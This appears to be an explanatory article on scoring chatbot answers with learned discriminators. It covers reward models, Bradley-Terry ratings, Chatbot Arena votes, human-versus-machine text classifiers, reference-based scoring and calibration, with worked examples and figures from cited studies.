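# Scoring chatbot answers with learned discriminators: methods and validity

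## What is being measured when one chatbot's answers are scored against another's?

A learned discriminator is a model trained to tell better answers from worse ones, or human writing from machine writing. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is used as the answer's score. For chatbots, the discriminator is usually a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people or other models have compared. To check whether a new chatbot improves on the old one, a team can run both on a thousand prompts and compare the scores of the two thousand answers without asking anyone to read them. The scores stand in for human judgement, so their meaning depends on how the human judges compared answers.

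### Answers without a key

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned to continue text. Such a program may follow a question with another question instead of an answer, so developers train it further on a large collection of instructions with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning. Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, contrast this with the older practice of teaching a system one task from labelled examples. A system taught that way can handle only new cases of the same task, whereas a model that learns from instructions can also take on tasks that its training never included.

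This breadth makes scoring hard. A program that sorts product reviews into positive and negative can be checked against an answer key, but a chatbot also gets questions with many good answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes one such prompt, taken from a collection of human comparisons, about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One model replied with 356 words and a numbered list of factors to consider. Another replied in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Neither is wrong, and a third good answer might have almost no wording in common with either.

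Before discriminators became common, researchers often scored generated text by its word overlap with a reference answer. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures the share of an answer's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and penalizes answers that are too short. ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the answer. These metrics did badly on open-ended text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the summary that human labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when the summaries came from ordinary models. For summaries from a better model trained using human preferences, the figure was about 50%, no better than chance.

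More recent results in *BLEUBERI* complicate this. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) had language models write reference answers for about 900 prompts on which people had already compared two chatbot answers. With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with the human choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an eight-billion-parameter reward model. ROUGE did about as well as BLEU. But always picking the longer answer matched the human choice 65.1% of the time, and BLEU with a single reference from a very small model agreed only 60.9% of the time. Most of the useful information seems to have come from the references. Overlap with an excellent answer is fair evidence of quality, but overlap with one arbitrary reference tells a developer very little, so the method needs an excellent answer to every prompt. Even with good references, BLEU did poorly in mathematics, where two correct expressions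 can look quite different.

### What a vote records

The alternative to a key is to ask people which answer they like better. The best-known example is Chatbot Arena, a public website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer, declares a tie, or selects "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. The designers chose comparisons over marks out of ten because they saw no way to hold thousands of strangers to one grading standard.

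The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of prompts on which people prefer one model's answer to another's, with a tie counting as half. In the early Arena data GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.68 against an older version of GPT-4 and 0.90 against the small Mistral 7B. To place many models on one list, Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *m* a number ξ and sets the chance that *m* beats *m′* at

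P(*m* beats *m′*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξₘ − ξₘ′))).

The formula uses only the difference between the two models' ratings. Adding ten to every model's rating would not change the result, so a rating is meaningful only relative to the others on the list.

On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of the next model, and the fifteenth model had 1,493. If these points follow the usual chess scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the leader would beat the runner-up in 51% of decisive votes and the fifteenth model in about 55%. Telling such closely matched models apart takes many votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires at least 1,000, and usually more, before a model is listed. Arena is now a company that also sells detailed evaluations to the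 laboratories whose models it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) puts the annualized revenue of that business at 100 million dollars. Discriminators offer a quicker method for developers who, for example, have a dozen trial versions to compare by the end of the day.

### How often people disagree

Two people comparing the same two answers often choose differently. The standard figures come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 labelers, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to 80 questions. Excluding ties, two labelers agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ties as a third option, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

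Agreement between raters varies a good deal with the material. When Chiang and colleagues had two experts compare GPT-4 Turbo with the much weaker Llama 2 13B, the experts agreed on 89.8% of the pairs. They agreed on 79.4% when the comparison was with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is closer in quality. On emotional conversations, agreement among the three raters in *AttuneBench* (2026) averaged 57.6%, and one pair of raters did no better than chance. Selection can produce very high figures. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, list a summarization dataset with 100% agreement because they kept only the comparisons on which all annotators had agreed. A low figure may still be well above chance. In *SocialArena* (2026), all three annotators chose the same one of four labels for only 39% of comparisons, but random guessing would have produced 6%.

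Careless errors average out, but much of the disagreement between annotators has other causes. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found clear splits over which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. They then read samples of these splits. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled splits in the first dataset and 44% in the second. A person who wants a list of factors for choosing a necklace and a person who wants two sentences are both reporting their preference correctly. An ambiguous prompt played a part in about a fifth of the sampled splits, and errors in the answers, which one annotator may catch and another miss, played a part in 14% and 24%.

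A discriminator can agree with people more often than they agree with one another, though people sometimes treat human agreement as a ceiling. Suppose that for every pair of answers, nine people in ten prefer the same one. Two people picked at random then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite agrees with a random person 90% of the time. This may be why GPT-4, working as an LLM judge (a general model prompted to compare answers), agreed with the 58 labelers 85% of the time, while they agreed with one another only 81% of the time.

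### One prompt, two scores

A discriminator can take the place of the voter. Suppose chatbots X and Y both answer the necklace question, and Y is the baseline, the model against which the developer measures X. The discriminator scores each answer separately, together with the question, and returns, say, 2.1 for X and 1.4 for Y (the numbers are invented). The developer records the difference, 2.1 − 1.4 = +0.7, as X's improvement over Y on that prompt. Repeating this across the test set gives one improvement per prompt. Together, these improvements form the improvement distribution, which the developer uses to compare the two models.

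The +0.7 supports the claim that X's answer to one prompt is better than Y's. A developer mostly wants to claim that X is the better model, but either claim can be true while the other is false.

Suppose models X and Y answer the same 100 prompts, and people prefer X's answer on 55 and Y's on 45. Discriminator P matches people's choices on 90 prompts, but its ten errors all fall on prompts where people chose X, perhaps because P overrates Y's style. P therefore counts 45 wins for X and 55 for Y, ranking the wrong model first despite being right on 90% of prompts. Discriminator Q matches people's choices on only 60 prompts, but 20 of its errors go against X and 20 against Y, so its count is 55 to 45, the same as people's. That exact balance is luck, but Q can rank X first without it. If Q erred on 40% of each model's wins, X would lose 22 of its 55 and gain 18 from Y, for a count of 51 to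 49. X would still lead, but the developer would need more prompts to detect the smaller gap.

Answer-level agreement is how often a discriminator picks the same answer from a pair as people do. Model-level agreement is how closely its ranking of models matches people's ranking. In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out that tests of automatic judges had mostly measured answer-level agreement, while developers were using the judges to rank models. They argue that for ranking models, the number of errors matters less than how the errors are distributed across the models.

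### Comparing two rankings

To measure model-level agreement, researchers mostly use one of two rank correlations, both of which run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Kendall's τ is the number of model pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that appear in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's ρ is based on the difference d between each model's two ranks. With *n* models and no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

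Here are four models that people rank A, B, C, D, and two discriminators that rank them differently.

| | A | B | C | D | Kendall's τ | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| Rank by discriminator P | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Rank by discriminator Q | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 |

Four models make six pairs. P reverses one pair, B and C, so τ = (5 − 1)/6. Q keeps A, B and C in order but moves D, the worst model, to the top. This reverses three pairs, so τ = 0. Spearman's ρ is even lower for Q because it squares the differences in rank, which gives D's jump of three places a lot of weight.

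A correlation over so few models proves little. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, four have a τ of 0.67 or more, so a random order does at least as well as P one time in six. Neither measure depends on the size of the gaps between models. Swapping two models that are a point apart on the Arena list lowers τ as much as swapping two neighbours a hundred points apart, although the first swap may only reflect noise in the human ranking.

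### Repeatable, and right about what?

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of what its users say it measures. A discriminator is very reliable in the narrow sense that a model scoring the same answer again returns almost the same number. A rule that counts words and always picks the longer answer is also consistent, and it matches human votes 65.1% of the time, but nobody would accept it as a measure of quality.

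Single human votes are far less repeatable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and favoured the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small and the answers draw on a user's personal history, but the result suggests that people disagree with one another partly because each person's own judgements vary.

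Large numbers of votes seem more reliable for comparing answers than for judging whether an answer is good. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and individual voters also chose that option more often over time. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. People's standard for an acceptable answer rose, while their view of which answer was better did not change. A "good" label from 2023 therefore means something different from the same label a year later, which is a reason to trust differences between scores more than the scores themselves.

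Close agreement among annotators does not show that their ratings are valid either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine annotators had a mean correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them is unlikely to explain why an automatic judge's ratings differ from theirs. But their ratings would correlate just as well if all nine had missed the same false statement.

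People sometimes miss false statements. Chiang and colleagues gave experts the prompts and answers from past Arena battles and told them to check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes a pair. Ordinary voters agreed with an expert 73% to 83% of the time, some 5 to 10 points less than the experts agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters and experts both preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B, but voters gave it a smaller lead, with a win rate of 81.2% compared with 89.4% and 86.9% from the two experts.

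Scores measure usefulness even less directly. Arena visitors vote after reading the answers, before anyone has run the code or cooked the recipe, and according to the paper they are probably mostly hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. A reward model trained on their votes can be a valid measure of what they prefer but a poor measure of what is true or what helps other people. Making it agree more closely with the votes would not fix this, because it would also reproduce the voters' oversights more closely.

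## Can a classifier that separates human from machine text measure quality?

A developer can also train a discriminator without votes. The developer collects human and chatbot answers to the same prompts, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and tests it on answers it was not trained on. The reasoning is that if even a good classifier does no better than chance, the chatbot's answers are just like human ones and therefore good. The method needs only human answers, and it works for open-ended prompts that have no answer key.

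The idea comes from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator produced images, and a discriminator estimated the probability that an image came from the real data rather than the generator. As the discriminator improved, the generator had to produce more realistic images to cause errors. To evaluate a chatbot, a developer trains only the discriminator and treats low accuracy as a good result for the chatbot.

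### What the best possible accuracy measures

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that a person gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the chatbot gives it. The discriminator returns D(y), its estimate of the probability that y is human. Training pushes it to maximize

(average of log D(y) over human answers) + (average of log(1 − D(y)) over the chatbot's answers).

The first part grows when human answers get high probabilities, and the second grows when the chatbot's answers get low ones. A single answer y contributes p(y) log D(y) + q(y) log(1 − D(y)) to the total. As Goodfellow and colleagues show, this is largest when

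D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

The ideal classifier therefore labels an answer human when people give it more often than the chatbot does. If half the test answers come from each source, it is right with probability ½ Σ max(p(y), q(y)), which simplifies to

best accuracy = ½ + ½ TV, where TV = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|.

TV, the total variation distance between the two distributions of text, runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no answer in common. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) give a proof in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*.

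Suppose someone asks "Are you coming to the party?" and only three replies are possible (the numbers are invented).

| | "Yes" | "Ya" | "Can I bring my sister?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Chatbot | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so TV is 0.3 and the best possible accuracy is 65%. To reach that accuracy, the classifier has to label every "Yes" as machine text, although "Yes" is a good reply and the most common one among people.

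A real classifier may perform worse than the ideal one. If it is right 80% of the time on a large test set, the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text must be at least 0.6, because the ideal classifier would do at least as well. An accuracy of 50% is harder to interpret, because the two kinds of text may be alike or the classifier may be bad.

### Two trials on dialogue

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) tried the method on Smart Reply, a Google feature that suggests email replies. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the emails, which made human evaluation difficult and an automatic judge attractive. Kannan and Vinyals replaced half of the real replies in a set of emails with replies from the Smart Reply model, then trained a second network to spot the replacements. This network was right 62.5% of the time, so the total variation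 distance (TV) between real and generated replies is at least 0.25.

Kannan and Vinyals then looked at which replies the discriminator scored as human, using 100 generated replies to each of 100 donated emails. Longer replies scored higher, even when they made no sense. Among replies of equal length, unusual wording scored higher. "Ya" ranked above "Yes", and "Thank you" never reached the top of the list. These patterns match known faults of reply generators, whose replies were too short and too bland. But a long, rambling reply is no better than a short one, and they had no evidence that people would give better ratings to a model with a lower detection rate.

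Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, named the measure adversarial success. It equals 1 minus the classifier's accuracy, so a system whose replies pass for human scores 0.5. They also pointed out that a classifier guessing at random is 50% accurate and therefore gives every system a perfect 0.5, however bad its replies are. To expose such classifiers, they built four test cases for which they knew the correct result in advance.

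| Examples with the label "human" | Examples with the label "machine" | Correct adversarial success | Random guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues | Human dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Machine dialogues | Machine dialogues | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | Random utterances | 0 | 0.5 |
| Human dialogues | The same, but with each reply replaced by the line after it | 0 | 0.5 |

The evaluator reliability error is the average distance from the correct result over the four cases. Random guessing gives an error of 0.25. The four classifiers that Li and colleagues tested had errors between 0.152 and 0.232, so the worst was barely better than guessing. The one they later used had an error of 0.193. If it got the first two cases right, its accuracy on the other two averaged only about 61%, where a perfect classifier would reach 100%. But it identified replies from some of the dialogue systems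 more than 95% of the time. It seems to have been much better at detecting machine wording than at detecting replies that did not fit the conversation.

The score can mislead even when all four cases come out well. One system's adversarial success was 0.049 when it always chose the most likely next word and 0.372 when it sampled words according to their probabilities, although one sampled reply was "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Li and colleagues therefore added a second check, which measures how well a classifier can separate a system's replies from randomly chosen human ones. A higher figure is better, since a relevant reply should differ from a random one. The figure was 94.5% for the most-likely-word replies and 67.9% for the sampled ones.

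People also compared a system trained against a discriminator with an older system. In three-turn conversations, they preferred the new system 72% of the time and the older one 10%, with ties for the rest. Yet the new system's adversarial success was only slightly higher, at 0.098 compared with 0.073 and 0.090 for two versions of the older system. The set of replies with the highest adversarial success included some that were incoherent or even ungrammatical.

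### Recognizable text need not be worse

A better classifier would have caught the incoherent replies but would not have helped with the larger problem. A classifier can use any difference between two sets of texts, including differences that do not matter to readers or that make the text better.

Hashimoto and colleagues measured this with news headlines. They varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, and had 20 people rate how typical each headline seemed. At the standard temperature of 1.0, a classifier that saw only these ratings could separate the model's headlines from human ones 71% of the time. At 0.7 its accuracy fell to 54%, so the model's headlines looked almost as good as real ones to the raters. But when the classifier could also see how probable the model found each headline, its accuracy rose from about 74% at the higher temperature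 to 87% at the lower one, because at the lower temperature the model almost never produced unusual headlines such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office". Total variation distance (TV) counts every good answer that a model leaves out as a defect. This is reasonable for a story generator that keeps telling the same story, but these omissions don't matter to someone who asks for a single headline.

Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, found the same conflict in passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. With no limit on word choice, a trained classifier recognized the machine text 79% of the time and student raters 71%. When the researchers restricted each choice to the 40 most likely words or word pieces, the classifier's accuracy rose to 88% while the students' fell to 64%. The restriction removed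 the odd words and contradictions that people notice, but it also made common words far too frequent, which a classifier detects easily. A developer who relied on the classifier to judge quality would have rejected the setting that looked more human to people.

Classifiers can also easily recognize chatbots much newer than GPT-2, and even tell them apart. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It named the right model for 97.1% of new answers, where guessing would get 20%. Word choice accounts for a lot of this. After the researchers removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of each answer, a classifier still reached 88.9%. Content matters too, since accuracy was 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the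 answers and 58.1% after it had summarized them. With four smaller models, asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered accuracy only from 96.3% to 91.4%.

The classifier could tell ChatGPT from Claude 99.3% of the time, but this doesn't show which is better. Total variation is symmetric, so swapping the two models leaves it unchanged. The same holds when one source is human. High accuracy shows that the chatbot's answers differ from human answers, but a chatbot that explained things more clearly than most people would be just as easy to detect as one that explained them badly. Treating different answers as worse made some sense in 2017, when people wrote far better replies than any program did, but it has become less reliable as the models have improved.

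Sun and colleagues also report that the classifier could barely distinguish between answers from a single model under different sampling settings. Its accuracy was at most 59.6%, where guessing gives 50%. A developer comparing a dozen trial versions of one chatbot may have a similar problem, with real differences in quality that are too small for a source classifier to detect.

### When human text gets the lower score

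Reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers, can score machine text above human text. Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) found in *ReMoDetect* that existing reward models tended to give higher scores to texts from aligned models, which are trained further to give answers people prefer, than to texts from people. A randomly chosen GPT-4 short story outscored a randomly chosen human one 92.8% of the time, and the average over stories, news and biomedical text was 79.0%. The gap was smaller for biomedical text, where the human writers were experts, and Lee and colleagues suggest that alignment training may concentrate on more ordinary kinds of writing.

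The two kinds of discriminator give conflicting scores on material like this. Making a chatbot's stories more like human writing would improve its adversarial success but probably lower its reward score. People may prefer the chatbot's stories to the human ones, or reward models may overrate chatbots' writing style. The scores alone are compatible with both explanations.

To build a detector, Lee and colleagues further trained a reward model on pairs in which the machine text was always labeled "preferred". They also added human texts that a model had partly rephrased, and ranked these between the human and machine texts. For GPT-4, the detection figure rose from 79.0% to 97.9%. Nobody had judged the quality of any text in those pairs. A discriminator can therefore have the form of a reward model and return similar-looking scores, even though its latest training taught it only to recognize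 machine text.

### Closeness to a chosen answer

Because a discriminator can easily learn to recognize a source, a developer can choose a better source for it to recognize. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes POLAR, a discriminator built on this principle. POLAR takes a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and gives the candidate a higher score the more it looks like the work of the reference's author. The "policy" in the title is a reinforcement learning term for a model considered as a way of choosing answers.

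Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers take the opening of a text and pick two models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 snapshots of one model at different points in its training. Model A continues the text twice, giving a₁ and a₂, and model B continues it once, giving b. With a₁ as the reference, POLAR learns to score a₂ above b by minimizing

−log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) ),

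where x is the opening, r is POLAR's score and σ is the logistic function, as in the Bradley-Terry model. No person labels anything at this stage, so the researchers could make it very large: the seven-billion-parameter version used 3.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and 912 graphics processors for 175 hours.

The second stage trains POLAR on human rankings of three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above the worst, with the same formula.

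Dou and colleagues tested POLAR in the same way, giving it people's favourite answer and checking whether it scored the runner-up above the third. The small version, with 1.8 billion parameters, was right 74.0% of the time. After only the first training stage, which teaches it to tell sources apart, it was right 66.3% of the time, about the same as an off-the-shelf measure of similarity in meaning (65.5%). That stage alone was therefore not enough to predict what people like. An ordinary reward model fifteen times as large reached 72.4% without seeing the favourite answer. The overall gap is small, but POLAR led by 85.5% to 56.6% on creative writing and by 79.8% to 54.8% on science and technology prompts.

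The first stage mattered more when Dou and colleagues used the scores to train chatbots. Training one chatbot with scores from the larger POLAR raised its average over 20 benchmarks from 56.5 to 63.2, while using a version trained without the first stage raised it to 60.8. Training the chatbot to copy the reference answers directly gave an average of 56.4, so the gain did not come from the references alone.

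Two examples in the paper illustrate what closeness means in practice. The first prompt asked how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gave the correct count in one line. POLAR rightly scored a reworded correct answer (−1.3) above a wrong answer in the reference's own wording (−9.5), but it heavily penalized a correct answer that first spelled out the letters (−6.5). The second prompt asked for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An exact copy of the reference scored 0.5. A fresh and equally apt joke scored −6.9, only slightly better than a near-copy of the reference that wrongly added dark wizards to the plot (−7.7).

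Like BLEU, the method needs an excellent reference answer to every prompt. It also has no obvious way to reward an answer that is better than the reference, because any departure from the reference tends to lower the score. The preference test could not reveal this weakness because its reference was always the answer that people had ranked first.

For chatbot training, the references came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models, so a high score meant an answer was close to what those models would write. This is reasonable when the aim is to bring a weaker model up to their level, but riskier when comparing chatbots. POLAR's first stage trains it to give higher scores to answers from the same source as the reference, and the second stage may not remove that tendency. If the references came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o's answers could score higher than equally good answers from other chatbots.

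## How does a reward model score an answer, and what does the number mean?

Most reward models can score an answer without a reference answer. The number's meaning depends on how the developer trained the model, usually on people's choices between pairs of answers. The number has no natural range and no label such as "good" or "poor".

### From choices to a score

Training starts with preference pairs. For Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the chatbot and chose the better one. They also marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 weekly batches. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how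 OpenAI got more pairs from each prompt by having labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but they are far from independent because each answer appears in eight of them. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so the researchers processed each ranking as one unit.

The developer then takes a language model that can already answer prompts and replaces its last layer. The original layer scores every possible next token, of which Llama 2 has 32,000. The new layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number, the reward r. The rest of the network keeps what it learned from text. Touvron and colleagues started from their own chat models because a reward model that lacked the chatbot's knowledge might favour answers the chatbot had made up.

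Finally, the developer adjusts the network's weights to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The Arena ratings use this same formula to compare chatbots instead of answers. The loss falls only when the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's, and training sets no target value for either score.

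Suppose the reward model gives chatbot X's answer 1.2 and chatbot Y's answer 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a person would prefer X's answer 69% of the time. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37 if the annotator chose X's answer and −log 0.31 = 1.17 if the annotator chose Y's. Training then raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. That factor is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Once the chosen answer leads by four points, the factor is only 0.02, so the pair has almost no further effect on training.

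*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that decide in a single step, still presents this recipe as the standard design, in sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

### A free constant for every prompt

Now add 100 to both scores. The answers have 101.2 and 100.4, the difference is still 0.8, and the loss is still 0.37. The same holds for any constant and for any number of answers, as long as every answer to the prompt gets the same addition. If r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where x is the prompt, y the answer and c any function of the prompt alone, then

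r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two such reward functions equivalent because they imply the same preferences, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

The Arena list also has a free constant, but only one for all the chatbots together, while a reward model has a separate one for every prompt. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, states that comparisons can fix the ratings up to one common shift only if they connect all the players, directly or through others. Arena's battles connect all the chatbots. But a preference pair always consists of two answers to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects an answer about necklaces to one about algebra.

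The comparison between two chatbots therefore uses score differences on the same prompt. Suppose chatbots X and Y score 1.2 and 0.4 on the necklace question, and −3.1 and −3.6 on an algebra question. X is ahead on both, but a developer who tested X only on algebra and Y only on necklaces would find Y ahead by 3.5 points. Adding 10 to both algebra scores would put X ahead by 6.5 instead, and the reward model would fit the preference data just as well. If both chatbots answer both questions, X's average lead is 0.65 whatever constant is added to each question's scores.

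Zero has no special meaning either. OpenAI shifted its reward model's scores so that answers written by its labelers averaged zero, which was convenient for the next stage of training. Other developers set the average over the training data to zero. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard test. An answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair, so an answer that scored −5 was probably the better one.

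A developer can train a reward model so that a score of zero has a meaning. Touvron and colleagues added a term to the loss of their separate safety reward model so that unsafe answers would score below zero. The share of unsafe answers scoring below zero rose from 73.0% to 90.4%.

### Do raw scores mean anything across prompts?

The loss doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores, but a trained network still gives each answer a specific score, and it uses the same weights for all prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives this as a reason why the classical theory does not apply directly to reward models. A network that has learned to recognize correct and complete answers may well give high scores to every answer to an easy question. Comparing raw scores across prompts could therefore be informative, even though the loss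 doesn't require it to be.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested this on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all 1,512 answers and kept the 30% that a reward model scored highest, regardless of prompt. Across six reward models, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for the whole pool. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, to remove the prompt's general level. This didn't change the order of the answers within any prompt, but the average rating of the kept answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three reward models with pairwise training, it fell by 0.15 to 0.33, so their raw levels gave some information about which prompts had good answers.

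Results were less encouraging on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, where differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but practically none of the variation in human ratings. A score cutoff that kept 30% of the answers in one half of the first dataset kept 26% to 35% in the other half, but for five of the six models it kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Some of that increase may reflect real differences, since the answers in the two datasets came from different sources.

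During Meta's annotation campaign, the annotators moved from simple prompts to harder ones over the weeks, and the reward scores of the chatbots' answers fell from batch to batch. Touvron and colleagues attributed the drop to the harder prompts, but someone who saw only the averages might have thought the chatbots had become worse.

Filtering a large pool of training data requires comparing answers to different prompts, and raw scores seem to be better than nothing for that. A developer comparing two chatbots can avoid such comparisons by giving both the same prompts.

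### What fixes the unit

A point has a fixed size, although the position of zero is arbitrary. The function σ has no adjustable slope, so each additional point of difference multiplies the predicted odds that people prefer the higher-scoring answer by e, about 2.7. If 69 people in 100 prefer X's answer, the average loss over all 100 is lowest when that answer scores log(0.69/0.31) = 0.8 points higher than the other.

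The unit therefore measures how consistently people choose one answer over another. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) presents the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of a broader model, in which the difference in quality that a person perceives varies randomly around the difference in scores. In the special case, this variation follows a logistic distribution, whose standard form has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A gap of two points means that about 88% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer, not that this answer is twice as good, or even much better. A small slip that everyone notices can produce a wider gap than a serious fault that half the readers miss.

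In practice, several things make this interpretation less accurate. Most pairs have only one label, and for a single label the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a large network that trains for too long will keep spreading its scores. Meta trained for one pass over the data, and Wang and colleagues also found that a second pass caused overfitting. Developers also change the loss. Touvron and colleagues subtracted a margin m inside the formula, −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m), with a larger m for stronger preferences, which pushed the scores towards the extremes. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), which covers a Chinese chatbot, instead describes adding a term that pulls scores towards zero, because they had varied too much during training.

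After such changes, a point in one reward model no longer equals a point in another. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) evaluated 27 models and compared them only by which answer each one scored higher. They used the size of the gap between scores only within a single model.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. When it gives the first answer a 70% chance of winning, people should prefer that answer about 70% of the time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a simple check that converts each score difference into a probability, sorts the pairs into ten bins by that probability, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of correct predictions. The expected calibration error is the average gap between these two values, weighted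 by the number of pairs in each bin.

Calibration and accuracy are separate properties. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten doesn't change which answer it prefers in any pair, but a difference of 0.8 becomes 8, and the predicted probability rises from 69% to 99.97%. A model that gave every answer the same score would predict 50% for every pair. If the order of the answers is random, those predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they give no information about which answer is better.

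A developer with some human labels can correct a scale that is too wide or too narrow. *WildReward* (2026) fitted a curve σ(a·d + b) to half of its test pairs, where d is the score difference and a and b are adjustable, and measured the calibration error on the other half. If a were 0.5 and b were 0, a difference of 0.8 would mean a 60% chance of winning rather than 69%. A low error after this step is evidence that larger differences go with more reliable predictions, but not that the original differences can be used in σ without the correction. The fitted values may also fail for other prompts or raters, because they describe one group's choices on one set of prompts.

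This matters when a developer averages the probabilities over many prompts, as the soft win rate does, but not when they only need to pick the better answer in a pair.

### Llama 2: scores against human ratings

Touvron and colleagues trained their reward models only on pairs of answers, and tested whether the scores could also measure the quality of single answers. They collected test prompts for helpfulness and safety, and had three annotators rate each answer's quality on a seven-point scale. They plotted the average reward score against the human rating and found the reward models "well calibrated" with people's preferences overall.

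The word has a looser sense here than in the previous section. A seven-point rating is not a probability, so the check tests whether scores rise with ratings and cannot show that a score gap of 0.8 means a 69% probability. The result is a plot with no correlation coefficient, and average scores can rise steadily with ratings even when the scores of individual answers overlap a lot. Still, the plotted answers came from many prompts, so a good match between scores and ratings is further evidence that raw scores can be informative beyond a single prompt.

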